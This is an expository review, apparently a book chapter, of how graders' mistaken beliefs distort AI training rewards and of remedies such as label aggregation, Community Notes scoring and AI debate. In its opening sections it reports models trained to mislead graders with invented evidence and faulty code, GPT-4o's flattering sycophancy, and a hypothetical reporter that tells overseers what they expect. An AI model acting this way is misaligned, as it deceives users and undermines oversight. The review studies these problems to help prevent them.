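A model can also win approval for answers that graders had no opinion about. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs. They then gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

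People approved of the question-answering models' outputs 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points more often after training, depending on the reward model, and of the programs 14.3 points more often, but the outputs were hardly more correct. Training with one of the reward models raised people's approval of wrong answers about a passage from 41.0 to 65.1 percent. The trained models selected or invented evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to use.

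The graders were unlikely to have firm beliefs about the passages or programs, so their errors probably came more from time pressure and persuasive arguments than from prior belief. The models were also much weaker than current ones. Still, the experiment shows that training can widen the gap between what people approve of and what is correct, even when nobody intends it.

### The GPT-4o rollback

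On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives several likely reasons why an update made its model more sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers, and believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

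The update had done well on OpenAI's tests, none of which measured sycophancy specifically, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. The graders in this case were also users, so a model that pleased the graders would please the users who tried it. Asking more users would probably have produced the same misleading result.

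Later research suggests that this reaction is common. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2026) in which sycophantic chatbots validated users almost 50 percent more than other people did when judging the same situations. Users preferred these chatbots to less agreeable ones and trusted them more. A developer who trains a model on such preferences would reward validation even when the user is in the wrong.

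Sycophancy can also increase without new training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a description of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. A sycophantic answer is weak evidence about what graders rewarded, because it may result from information the model received about its user.

### The human simulator

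A model that always gave the answer its grader would give could earn full reward without being truthful. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explore this possibility in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with a thought experiment about an AI that guards a diamond.

The system predicts what a security camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people choose actions for which the predicted video looks good. A complicated plan might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. To predict that video accurately, the system must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Its developers therefore train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using simple cases in which people can tell what happened.

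The reporter could learn to do this in two ways. A direct translator would put what the system has worked out about the diamond into terms people understand. A human simulator would work out what a person watching the video would believe and give that as its answer. Both answer correctly when people can see what happened. If somebody has secretly replaced the diamond, the direct translator reports that it is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

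If graders are wrong about five of 100 training questions, a direct translator that always tells the truth matches 95 of their verdicts, while a human simulator matches all 100 because it reproduces their mistakes. Training would therefore favour the simulator. If those five labels were corrected, the two would score equally well, and nothing in the data would favour the translator. Christiano and colleagues are mostly concerned with this harder case, in which people make no mistakes on the training questions.

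The sugar question, unlike the diamond example, doesn't involve a fact hidden from the graders. A model's training text probably includes both the trials and many parents' stories, so the model could produce either answer. If the reward depends on graders who believe the stories, a human simulator will repeat the stories even to a user who doubts them. A sycophantic model would instead agree with the user.

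The thought experiment shows what a model could learn under this reward, but it isn't evidence that any current model works this way. Simulating a person's beliefs on every subject may be harder than reporting the facts, and Christiano and colleagues discuss ways to make training favour the direct translator. But a model could learn a few popular misconceptions that graders reliably reward without simulating everything they believe.

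### Where human judgments remain in 2026

Developers now avoid human verdicts for many tasks. A program can check a mathematical answer or run tests on code. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes training with such checks as the method of choice for improving models' reasoning. A grader's opinion doesn't affect the score, although a person may have written the answer key or the tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends making tasks checkable whenever possible, but says this mostly can't be done for open-ended helpfulness, where developers still need learned reward models.

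For tasks between these extremes, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria with a weight for each. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is

reward = (total weight of all criteria met) / (total of the positive weights)

Suppose an expert who believes that sugar causes hyperactivity writes a rubric for the parent's question. An answer gets four points for warning about this effect, two for suggesting how to cut down on sweets and two for being clear. A false answer that does all three earns all eight points. A true answer that is clear and offers the same suggestions earns only four, however accurately the judge applies the rubric. If 100 graders had judged the answers instead, the sceptics among them would have reduced the false answer's advantage, but the rubric applies one person's belief to every answer.

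People remain involved in much of this work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, covers training with criteria written by experts. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes a method that extracts rubrics from people's written critiques and uses them to train a model to write new ones. In *Rubricon* (2026), a model writes the training rubrics, but the researchers judged the result with expert-written rubrics. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trains a model for creative writing without human preference data, though people still compared its writing with the original model's.

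Training can still reward agreement when AI judges replace human graders. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had AI judges turn values such as empathy and supportiveness into rubrics, then trained a small model on them. Rubrics that emphasised these values produced inappropriate agreement about 3 percentage points more often than rubrics that played them down. The effect was modest, and the researchers had chosen values likely to cause it. AI judges can also grade by their own beliefs, as the judges that overruled an answer key did.

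Errors by AI judges may matter less than one would expect. Plesner and colleagues trained models on medical, legal and financial tasks with various AI judges and compared each judge's verdicts with those of stronger reference models. The judges that agreed most with the reference models didn't always produce the best models, although very weak judges could do serious harm. However, the reference models also scored the finished models, so a mistake that all the judges shared could have gone unnoticed. In a small human check, two experts reviewed 50 of one reference model's verdicts and found no errors, but they could have found only errors they recognised.

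AI companies publish little about how much human judgments count in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in its training section but doesn't state what part human ratings play in it. OpenAI's card for an earlier model, GPT-5.6, lists material from users, human trainers and researchers among the model's training data. In 2025, OpenAI used people's preferences and measurements of correctness to train the part of ChatGPT that decides which model should answer a question (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 has a section on crowd workers.

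The calculation about the 70 percent majority therefore applies to only part of current training. It matters most for subjects such as health, parenting and politics, where a program often can't check the answer and graders probably already have opinions.

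## Correcting labels for what graders believe

A developer who knew that most graders were wrong about sugar could show them the trials. But developers often don't know which of their graders' beliefs are false, and may have hired the graders because nobody has checked the answers yet. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get better labels from people who may be mistaken.

### Changing the grading form

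The easiest thing to change is the form that graders fill in. A developer can ask graders to list the answer's claims and judge each one. For the chatbot's sentence about sugar, the list would be "Controlled trials have not found that sugar makes children hyperactive" and "Many parents report that it does." A grader who judges the first claim by itself may be less likely to confuse it with "Sugar has no effect on children," which she would reject. But if she has misread the answer, her list will contain the same mistake. It is safer to have other people write the list, preferably two who disagree about sugar.

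A single accuracy rating can be a poor measure of whether someone believes a claim. In *Birdwatch*, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) showed Twitter users potentially misleading tweets, some with a corrective note by another user. Participants rated each tweet's accuracy and said whether they agreed with a statement of its main claim. The two answers had a correlation of only 0.45 among people who saw no note and 0.29 among those who did. The notes made people much less likely to agree with the claims but had no significant effect on the accuracy ratings. The researchers suspect that some people accepted that a claim was false but still called the tweet accurate because they felt it expressed a larger truth. Conversely, the sugar grader could mark a true sentence about trials as inaccurate because she dislikes its message.

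A developer can also require graders to cite evidence for each verdict, assuming they will look for evidence on both sides. The sugar grader could cite the pooled studies that link sugary drinks to ADHD symptoms, even though those studies don't show what controlled trials found. A reviewer could at least see that her evidence doesn't match the claim. The crowd workers who checked politicians' statements had to cite a web page for every judgment, and they still agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance. That study had no comparison group without the requirement, so it doesn't show whether citing evidence helped.

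If the developer records each grader's belief first, it could also correct the labels by giving believers and sceptics equal total weight. In the earlier example, where 70 percent of graders prefer the false answer about sugar, this would reduce support for that answer to 50 percent and its extra reward from 0.85 to zero. The reward model would then score the two answers equally, which is an improvement, but it wouldn't have learned which one is true. The developer also has to know in advance which beliefs to ask about.

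Instructions alone don't always reduce belief bias. The Plymouth students accepted believable but invalid conclusions about as often when the researchers stressed the logical standard as in the previous experiment. Telling the AI judge GPT-4o to ignore outside knowledge helped much more when the answer key was absurd than when it was wrong but plausible. Narrower questions may help more, since the beliefs of Koehler's scientists affected their specific judgments less than their broad ones. Soprano found that having crowd workers rate several aspects of truthfulness separately made their judgments easier to interpret. None of these studies measured how much using a list of claims or requiring evidence reduces belief bias in people who grade AI answers.

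### Estimating each grader's reliability

Instead of changing the form, a developer can analyse the finished labels. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for combining judgments when nobody has the correct answers, and applied it to doctors' assessments of patients. It estimates the true labels and each grader's error rates together:

1. Guess the true label of every answer, usually by majority vote.
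2. Compare each grader's labels with these guesses to estimate how often she rejects true answers and accepts false ones.
3. Recalculate the probability that each answer is true, giving more weight to graders with low error rates.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

If a grader is equally accurate on true and false answers, with accuracy a, her vote changes the log-odds that an answer is true by

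ln[a / (1 − a)]

A vote from someone who is right 90 percent of the time counts for 2.2, a vote from someone who is right 60 percent of the time counts for 0.4, and a vote from someone who guesses counts for 0. The method works well when only some graders are careless, because careless graders disagree with everyone else at random.

But the method assumes that graders make their mistakes independently, and a shared belief breaks this assumption. Suppose five graders each score 100 answers, of which 20 are about sugar. Half of the answers on each subject are true. On the 80 answers about other subjects, each grader is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. On the sugar answers, the three graders who share a belief about sugar are always wrong, and the two who doubt it are always right.

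| | Each of the three believers | Each of the two sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy | 72% | 92% |
| Accuracy the method estimates | about 92% | about 71% |
| Weight of one vote | 2.5 | 0.9 |

The method starts from the majority vote, which is wrong about every sugar answer. It therefore counts the sceptics' correct labels as errors and gives their votes less weight. It ends up assigning a probability of more than 99 percent to the wrong label for each sugar answer. A simple count would at least have shown that the graders were split three to two. The sceptics also lose influence over the other 80 answers, where they are as accurate as the other graders.

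Developers often add test questions with known answers to measure graders' accuracy directly. In this example, test questions on other subjects wouldn't help, because all five graders would score about 90 percent on them. Test questions about sugar would identify the believers, but the developer would need to know the truth about sugar to write them.

### The answer that is more popular than people expect

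A majority can be wrong even when others in the group know the answer. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed a way to find those people's answer without knowing who they are. Everyone answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted on average.

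Prelec and his colleagues asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, probably because they knew it as a large, historic city in the state, and they expected almost everyone to agree. Those who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expected to be in the minority. More people said no than the respondents had predicted, so the rule gives "no" as the answer. Weighting votes by confidence would not have helped, because both groups were about equally confident.

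Suppose 30 percent of graders say that sugar has no effect on children's behaviour. Graders who think it has an effect predict on average that 9 percent will answer "no effect", and those who think it has none predict 29 percent. The average prediction across all graders is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 29 = 15 percent. The actual share of 30 percent is higher than that, so "no effect" wins, although 70 percent of graders voted against it.

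The argument for the rule compares two possible worlds. Suppose 30 percent of people would say "no effect" if that were true, and only 5 percent would say it if sugar did make children hyperactive. People know both figures but aren't sure which world they live in, so they predict a share between 5 and 30 percent. The actual share will therefore be above the average prediction if "no effect" is true and below it if "no effect" is false. Prelec and colleagues proved that, under assumptions like these, the rule always selects the best answer given the available evidence, and that no method based only on votes and confidence can do so.

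They tested it on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, the market price of artworks, and skin lesions that dermatologists judged to be benign or malignant. The rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items for which people also gave their confidence, it made 24.2 percent fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. Compared with majority voting, it reduced errors most for state capitals, by 48 percent, and by only 14 percent for general knowledge. On most general-knowledge questions, people predicted a nearly even split, so the rule had little chance to overturn the majority.

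The results for art show a shared error. Art professionals know that expensive works are rare, so they tend to guess low. When a work was worth $100,000, an average professional had a 30 percent chance of valuing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10 percent of the time. Each person had reasonably allowed for the rarity of expensive works, and the vote counted that allowance once for every person. The rule corrected for this by accepting a high price when only about 25 percent of the panel voted for it.

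The rule works on the sugar question only if some graders know the truth and know that they are outnumbered. Suppose the sceptics assume that most people have heard of the trials, as the curse of knowledge might lead them to do, and predict that 80 percent will say "no effect." The average prediction rises to 30.3 percent, slightly more than the actual 30, so the rule picks the false answer. If nobody in the group knows about the trials, the predictions cannot reveal the mistake. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can fail when people's evidence is incomplete or misleading.

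A minority's answer can also be surprisingly popular without being right, because people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. If both camps overestimate their own share by ten points, believers predict 20 percent for "no effect" and sceptics predict 40 percent, which averages 26 percent across the whole group. The actual share is 30 percent, so the rule picks the minority's answer, and it would do so even if that answer were wrong. In the 2017 tests the rule reduced errors overall, so people's predictions must have contained more information than this. Those tests did not involve grading AI answers, so a developer would want to try the rule on questions with known answers before letting it overrule a majority.

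Graders can also cheat by predicting a low share for the answer they want to win. Prelec and his colleagues suggest paying people under a scoring scheme that rewards honest answers and accurate predictions. Later researchers adapted the voting rule to other kinds of question. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends it to rankings, which could suit graders who rank several chatbot answers. *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior* (2021) asks each person for just one answer that others might give, which is easier than predicting percentages.

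### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), looks for agreement between opposing camps. Users write notes to correct or add context to posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. Wojcik and colleagues, who developed the method at Twitter when the system was called Birdwatch, predict the rating that user u gives note n as

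r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

Ratings run from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), and the terms on the right have these meanings:

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is how generous this rater is compared with others.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a single axis of opinion. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.
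- iₙ, the note intercept, is how helpful raters find the note after allowing for their generosity and opinions.

The computer estimates all the terms from the ratings, without any labels for who is on which side, and places people who rate notes alike close together. A note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 to be shown.

Suppose 80 percent of raters are at +1 on the axis and the rest are at −1, all are equally generous, and μ is 0.30. One note appeals to 90 percent of the larger camp and 10 percent of the smaller one. Another appeals to 75 percent of each. Overall approval is almost the same, at 74 and 75 percent, but the intercept depends on the midpoint between the two camps' approval rates, regardless of the camps' sizes. Ignoring the adjustments described next, the first note has an intercept of 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 and the second has 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45, so only the second passes.

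Fitting the formula means minimising prediction errors plus a penalty for large terms. The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on positions, so the fit attributes as much approval as possible to shared opinion before raising the note's intercept. The penalty also keeps the intercepts of notes with few ratings closer to zero. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), it now works as if every note started with about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. By that estimate, a note whose intercept would eventually settle at 0.60 needs about 18 ratings to reach 0.40.

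A developer could use the same formula on graders' verdicts, with chatbot answers in place of notes. It would remove much of the effect of a belief that divides the camps, but not of a belief they share. Suppose the main axis is political and 70 percent of graders on both the left and the right believe in the sugar effect. With μ still at 0.30, the false answer gets an intercept of 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 and passes, while the true answer gets 0.30 − 0.30 = 0 and fails. If the axis separated sugar believers from sceptics instead, each camp would approve only the answer it believes, so both answers would have an intercept of 0.20 and neither would pass.

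One axis may not be enough. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the formula to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes. Adding a second axis clearly improved predictions of ratings they had held back, while a third added almost nothing. They interpret the first axis as left against right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. When they estimated raters' positions without any notes about COVID or Ukraine, the second axis still helped predict how those people rated notes on both subjects. A belief about what medical trials show could plausibly be more closely tied to this kind of trust than to party.

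Notes that divided raters along the second axis were much less likely to be published. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5 percent of those that divided them least on the second axis and 11.7 percent of those that divided them most. Adding the axis to the formula wouldn't by itself get more of these notes published, because their intercepts stayed low. Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should publish them, and some may simply be less helpful.

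Other evaluations measured how the published notes affect readers. In a December 2021 survey, Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw notes chosen by the formula were 41 percent less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. Notes chosen because at least 84 percent of raters approved reduced agreement by 22 percent. In a larger survey in April 2022, the formula's notes reduced agreement by 26 percent, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. The notes persuaded people, but persuasive notes can be wrong. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system in different languages, cites evidence that notes rated helpful also tend to be accurate, at least in some domains. It adds that the method can't correct biases of omission, which arise when nobody writes a note.

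The method also leaves most notes unpublished; X published only 10.85 percent of those that Andreou and Sirivianos analysed. A platform can accept this because showing a bad note may do more harm than showing none. A developer who kept only the labels that passed such a test would discard most of the data, especially on contested subjects, where graders' beliefs matter most.

Community Notes also makes the same error as Dawid and Skene's method when it uses agreement to decide whose ratings to trust. The 2022 version dropped raters who matched the provisional result on less than 66 percent of the notes used to check them. If 30 of 100 answers were about sugar, a sceptic who was always right about sugar and 90 percent accurate elsewhere would match a believing majority about 63 percent of the time, so the system would remove her.

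People may also change their ratings to avoid this. In September 2022, the platform began to base users' right to write notes on how often their ratings matched the final outcome. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, compared ratings before and after the change. The share of raters on the majority's side of the axis rose from 58.4 to 63.1 percent, and those on the minority side moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well their position matched the note's fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The researchers conclude that people in the minority were giving the ratings they expected to match the final outcome. But Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, which may also have changed how people took part.

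Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable their ratings are, after allowing for their opinions and generosity, instead of by whether they agree with the outcome. Their method predicted new ratings better than the platform's did. It would stop the system from penalising the sugar sceptics for being in the minority. But a believer who always votes according to her belief is just as predictable as a sceptic who does the same, so the method wouldn't show which of them is right.

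### Inferring what a mistaken grader values

The remedies so far try to replace a wrong verdict with a right one. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Leon Lang and Patrick Forré suggest keeping the verdict and changing what a developer concludes from it. In their example, people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by judging videos of it. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. Ordinary training rewards the hand for being in front of the ball. A developer who knew that people thought they had seen a grasp could conclude from the same approval that people value grasping.

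The theory describes each thing an AI does by a list of features, such as accuracy and clarity. Let λ be the actual strengths of these features in an answer, ε the strengths the grader believes they have, and R the value she places on each. Then

her score = ε · R

what the answer is really worth to her = λ · R

The dot means multiplying each feature's strength by its value and adding the results. The developer knows her scores and is assumed to know λ and ε. The task is to find R from the first equation and use it in the second.

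Suppose the sugar grader gives the clear, true answer one point and the clear, false answer four.

| Answer | Accurate? | Accurate in her view? | Clear? | Her score | Real worth by her values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Trials have not found an effect" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| "Trials have found an effect" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The grader thought the true answer was clear but not accurate and gave it one point, so clarity is worth one point to her. She thought the false answer was both clear and accurate and gave it four, so accuracy is worth three. Since the true answer is actually the accurate one, by her own values it is worth four points and the false one is worth one. Correcting her scores this way gives the right ranking because she values accuracy and is wrong only about which answer has it.

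This works when the scores leave no relevant doubt about her values. If two different sets of values would produce all the scores she gave, they must also agree about the worth of every answer the AI could produce. Lang and Forré call a belief model with this property complete. In symbols, let D be the difference between any two sets of values the developer considers possible. Completeness requires that

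if ε · D = 0 for everything she scored, then λ · D = 0 for everything the AI could do.

One way to guarantee this is to show the grader answers varied enough that each real combination of features is a weighted sum of combinations she believed she saw. She doesn't have to perceive any particular answer correctly.

In one example, an evaluator scores four pieces of code and doesn't notice that one has a security flaw. Since she never believes she is looking at a flaw, the developer can't tell from her scores how much she dislikes flaws. The scores are even consistent with her liking them. If she also scores code in which she does notice a flaw, the developer can work out her values, even though she still misses the first flaw. Knowing something about people's values in advance can also make up for a missing score. In another example, the developer needs a child's scores for four stories to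 learn her tastes, but three are enough if the developer knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons by the same amount.

In practice, nobody has a complete list of a grader's features and beliefs. Lang and Forré prove that a substitute model is enough if it is complete and can represent every combination of values and scores that the true model can. They suggest building one from the internal workings of a capable AI model. The developer would take one set of features, standing for λ, from the AI model as it is. The developer would take a second set, standing for ε, from the same model prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or from a less capable version saved earlier in training. The developer would then fit values to the graders' scores using the second set and apply those values to the first.

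They call the imitation of human beliefs the most speculative part of the proposal. A model that can imitate what a person would say may not internally represent the world as she does. An earlier version of a model might also be a poor stand-in for the sugar grader, because it could know less about the trials without sharing her false belief that sugar makes children hyperactive.

The paper contains proofs and small worked examples but no experiments. It assumes that a grader's score is a weighted sum of features and that the substitute model fits exactly. It also mostly assumes that graders give numerical scores. When they only choose between two answers, as they often do in RLHF, the proposed method is no longer guaranteed to recover their values. For the sugar question, the developer would also need a model that represents the trial results correctly, and would have to know that the grader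 doesn't.

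## Oversight by judges who already hold a view

Lang and Forré's method, like most of the other remedies, corrects a grader's verdict after she gives it, whereas debate changes what she reads before she decides. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and attack each other's case, and a person, called the judge, picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 for questions where people struggle to evaluate an AI's answer on their own. A judge does much the same job as a grader and can bring the same beliefs to it.

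### Two advisers or one

In a debate about sugar, one system would argue that it makes children hyperactive and the other that it doesn't. If the first cites parents' reports, the second can reply that mothers in the 1994 experiment rated their sons as more hyperactive after a placebo. The judge doesn't have to know about that experiment beforehand, because the second system has a reason to bring it up.

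Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. In the standard version, they assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right half the time. In open consultancy, the AI argues for whichever answer it chooses, which is closer to how people use chatbots. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also compared debate with the judge answering unaided. Without a comparison like this, a judge who already knew the answer would make debate look effective.

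In much of the early research, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), AI systems that could read a science-fiction story argued about it in front of judges who couldn't. These judges were very different from the sugar grader, because people don't have firm beliefs about a story they haven't read.

### How large an advantage truth needs

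Debate can work only if arguing for the truth is easier than arguing for a falsehood. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a mathematical framework in which a debate design is good if the answer that persuades the judge most is also accurate. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes measuring oversight methods in a similar way, by how much better an AI system scores for telling the truth than for deceiving the judge.

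The advantage that truth needs depends on what the judge believes beforehand. Suppose a debate multiplies her odds on the true answer by k. If she gave that answer a probability of q before the debate, then

odds on the true answer afterwards = k × q / (1 − q)

A neutral judge, with q at 50 percent, will choose the true answer if k is above 1. A judge who gave the true answer 30 percent needs a k above 2.3, and one who gave it 10 percent needs a k above 9. If the sugar grader is 99 percent sure that she is right, k has to exceed 99.

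Training requires less, because the true side only has to win more often than it loses. Suppose 70 percent of judges believe in the sugar effect, and the sceptics choose the true answer 95 percent of the time after a debate. The true side will win most debates if it persuades more than 31 percent of the believers. If 90 percent of judges were believers, the threshold would be 45 percent.

### Mainstream and sceptical judges of COVID-19 claims

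In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) selected judges by their beliefs about COVID-19, choosing 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as one that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. Judges first marked a claim true or false and said how confident they were. They then followed three rounds of debate or consultancy, during which they could ask questions, and answered again. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultant.

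The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Consultancy, in which judges hear from a single adviser, made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate. Rahman and colleagues conclude that mainstream judges benefit most from debate, but this holds only when debate is compared with consultancy. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, while sceptics were only 4.7 points more accurate, a difference that could be due to chance.

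Mainstream judges did badly with a consultant because they were easy to talk out of correct answers. When a consultant argued against a judge who was right, mainstream judges switched to the wrong answer 60 percent of the time and sceptics 39 percent. When consultants argued against judges who were wrong, 75 percent of the judges switched to the right answer. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often made judges resist, but based on these figures, many judges seem to have given in too readily.

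As the odds formula predicts, debate corrected mistaken answers less often when judges had been more confident in them: 62 percent at low confidence, 50 percent at moderate confidence and 33 percent at high confidence. Consultancy corrected 42 percent of the high-confidence mistakes. The difference between 33 and 42 percent isn't statistically significant, but a plausible explanation is that one side in a debate always gives a mistaken judge new reasons to keep her answer.

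The experiment's main weakness is that the two groups began with almost the same accuracy. The sceptics' general beliefs about COVID-19 hardly affected how often they were right about these particular claims. For example, someone who trusts masks can easily be wrong about cloth masks. The study therefore shows that debate can help people with either outlook, but it's a weak test of whether debate can overcome a belief that leads people to the wrong answer.

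### Little-known science and a false starting belief

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tied the general belief more closely to the specific question. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each topic, they wrote a true and a false general belief, and pairs of specific statements that fitted one or the other. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is more likely to accept that American policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research. About half of the judges held the false general belief.

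A total of 507 people took part in five experiments. In the basic experiment, each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater wrote three turns of up to 100 words. Because a person judged only one debate, earlier debates could not have influenced their choices, whereas they might have influenced Rahman's judges.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, a statistically significant gain. Consultancy made people more confident but did not clearly change accuracy, which went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

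The two groups started at different levels of accuracy, which weakens this comparison. The debate group began at 41 percent, well below the 50 percent that guessing would give, and the consultancy group began slightly above 50. If debate had only made people doubt themselves and guess again, their accuracy would still have risen to 50 percent, which is more than half of the gain. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, the final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy could easily be due to chance. Rahman's larger experiment, in which both groups began at about the same level, is better evidence that two advisers are better than one.

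Carro and colleagues also tested whether the correction spread to related questions. Some judges read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about another on the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4 percent, compared with 50.6 percent before the debate. The increase would fit a change in their general belief about the topic, but it wasn't statistically significant.

The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no experts in the subjects checked them. If an answer in the key is wrong, a judge whom the debate persuades of the truth is counted as misled. The questions also depended on unfamiliar facts rather than long chains of reasoning. They worked well for measuring changes of belief, but they were much simpler than the work that people will need help overseeing.

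The false beliefs in this experiment were probably not very firm, either. A person can be wrong about supersonic aircraft without ever having argued about them, while many parents believe they have seen sugar affect their children. Judges who began with less confidence gained about four points more from debate than the others. The difference wasn't significant, but it was in the same direction as Rahman's result.

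### When the belief is about the model

A judge can also hold a prior belief about the AI system itself. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told judges that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The model answered about 75 percent of the questions correctly. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and the artificial language Lojban, and few judges could have answered them without help.

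In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5 and answered again. Before the discussion, half of them also read two AI-written arguments, one for each possible answer, in what amounts to a single-turn debate. Judges who read the arguments got 73 percent of their final answers right, compared with 69 percent for the others. The arguments did not reliably improve accuracy overall, and both groups scored below the model's own 75 percent.

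On the questions that the model got wrong, though, judges who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The arguments also made judges more reluctant to adopt the model's answer. A judge who began undecided and moved by the average amount would have ended 74 percent sure of the model's answer after reading the arguments, and 83 percent sure without them.

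Such caution can lower judges' accuracy when the model is right. If the model is right 75 percent of the time, caution raises overall accuracy only if the gain on questions the model gets wrong is more than three times the loss on the others. At 95 percent, the gain has to be more than 19 times the loss. But a developer who wants judges to catch a good model's rare errors might accept lower overall accuracy.

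The second study gave judges more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each assessed 48 answers by GPT-4 and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also received a list of questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research. Those with the list judged 73 percent of the answers correctly, compared with 74 percent for those without it. Anyone who accepted every answer would have scored 75 percent.

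The list may have failed because it wasn't very good. For the 12 questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts thought only 39 percent of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

Judges also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. In a 2026 version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues quote judges who found nothing that contradicted the AI and took this as confirmation. The researchers call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits existing beliefs.

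Some of this increase may have been reasonable. Suppose research exposes 30 percent of the model's errors and never casts doubt on a correct answer. A judge who starts out 75 percent confident in an answer and finds no contradiction should then become 81 percent confident (0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7)). This holds even when the model is wrong, because she can't tell when that is. But if her research would almost never expose an error, finding nothing should hardly change her confidence. If the judges made a mistake, it was overestimating how much their searches could reveal.

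Recchia and colleagues also questioned a 2022 result from Samuel Bowman and his colleagues, who had found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Bowman's team suggested that people had done well by cross-examining the model. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations about factual knowledge and found that people who ended with the right answer had sent fewer messages than those who ended with a wrong one, an average of 4.5 compared with 5.6. Accuracy was highest when people hadn't consulted the model.

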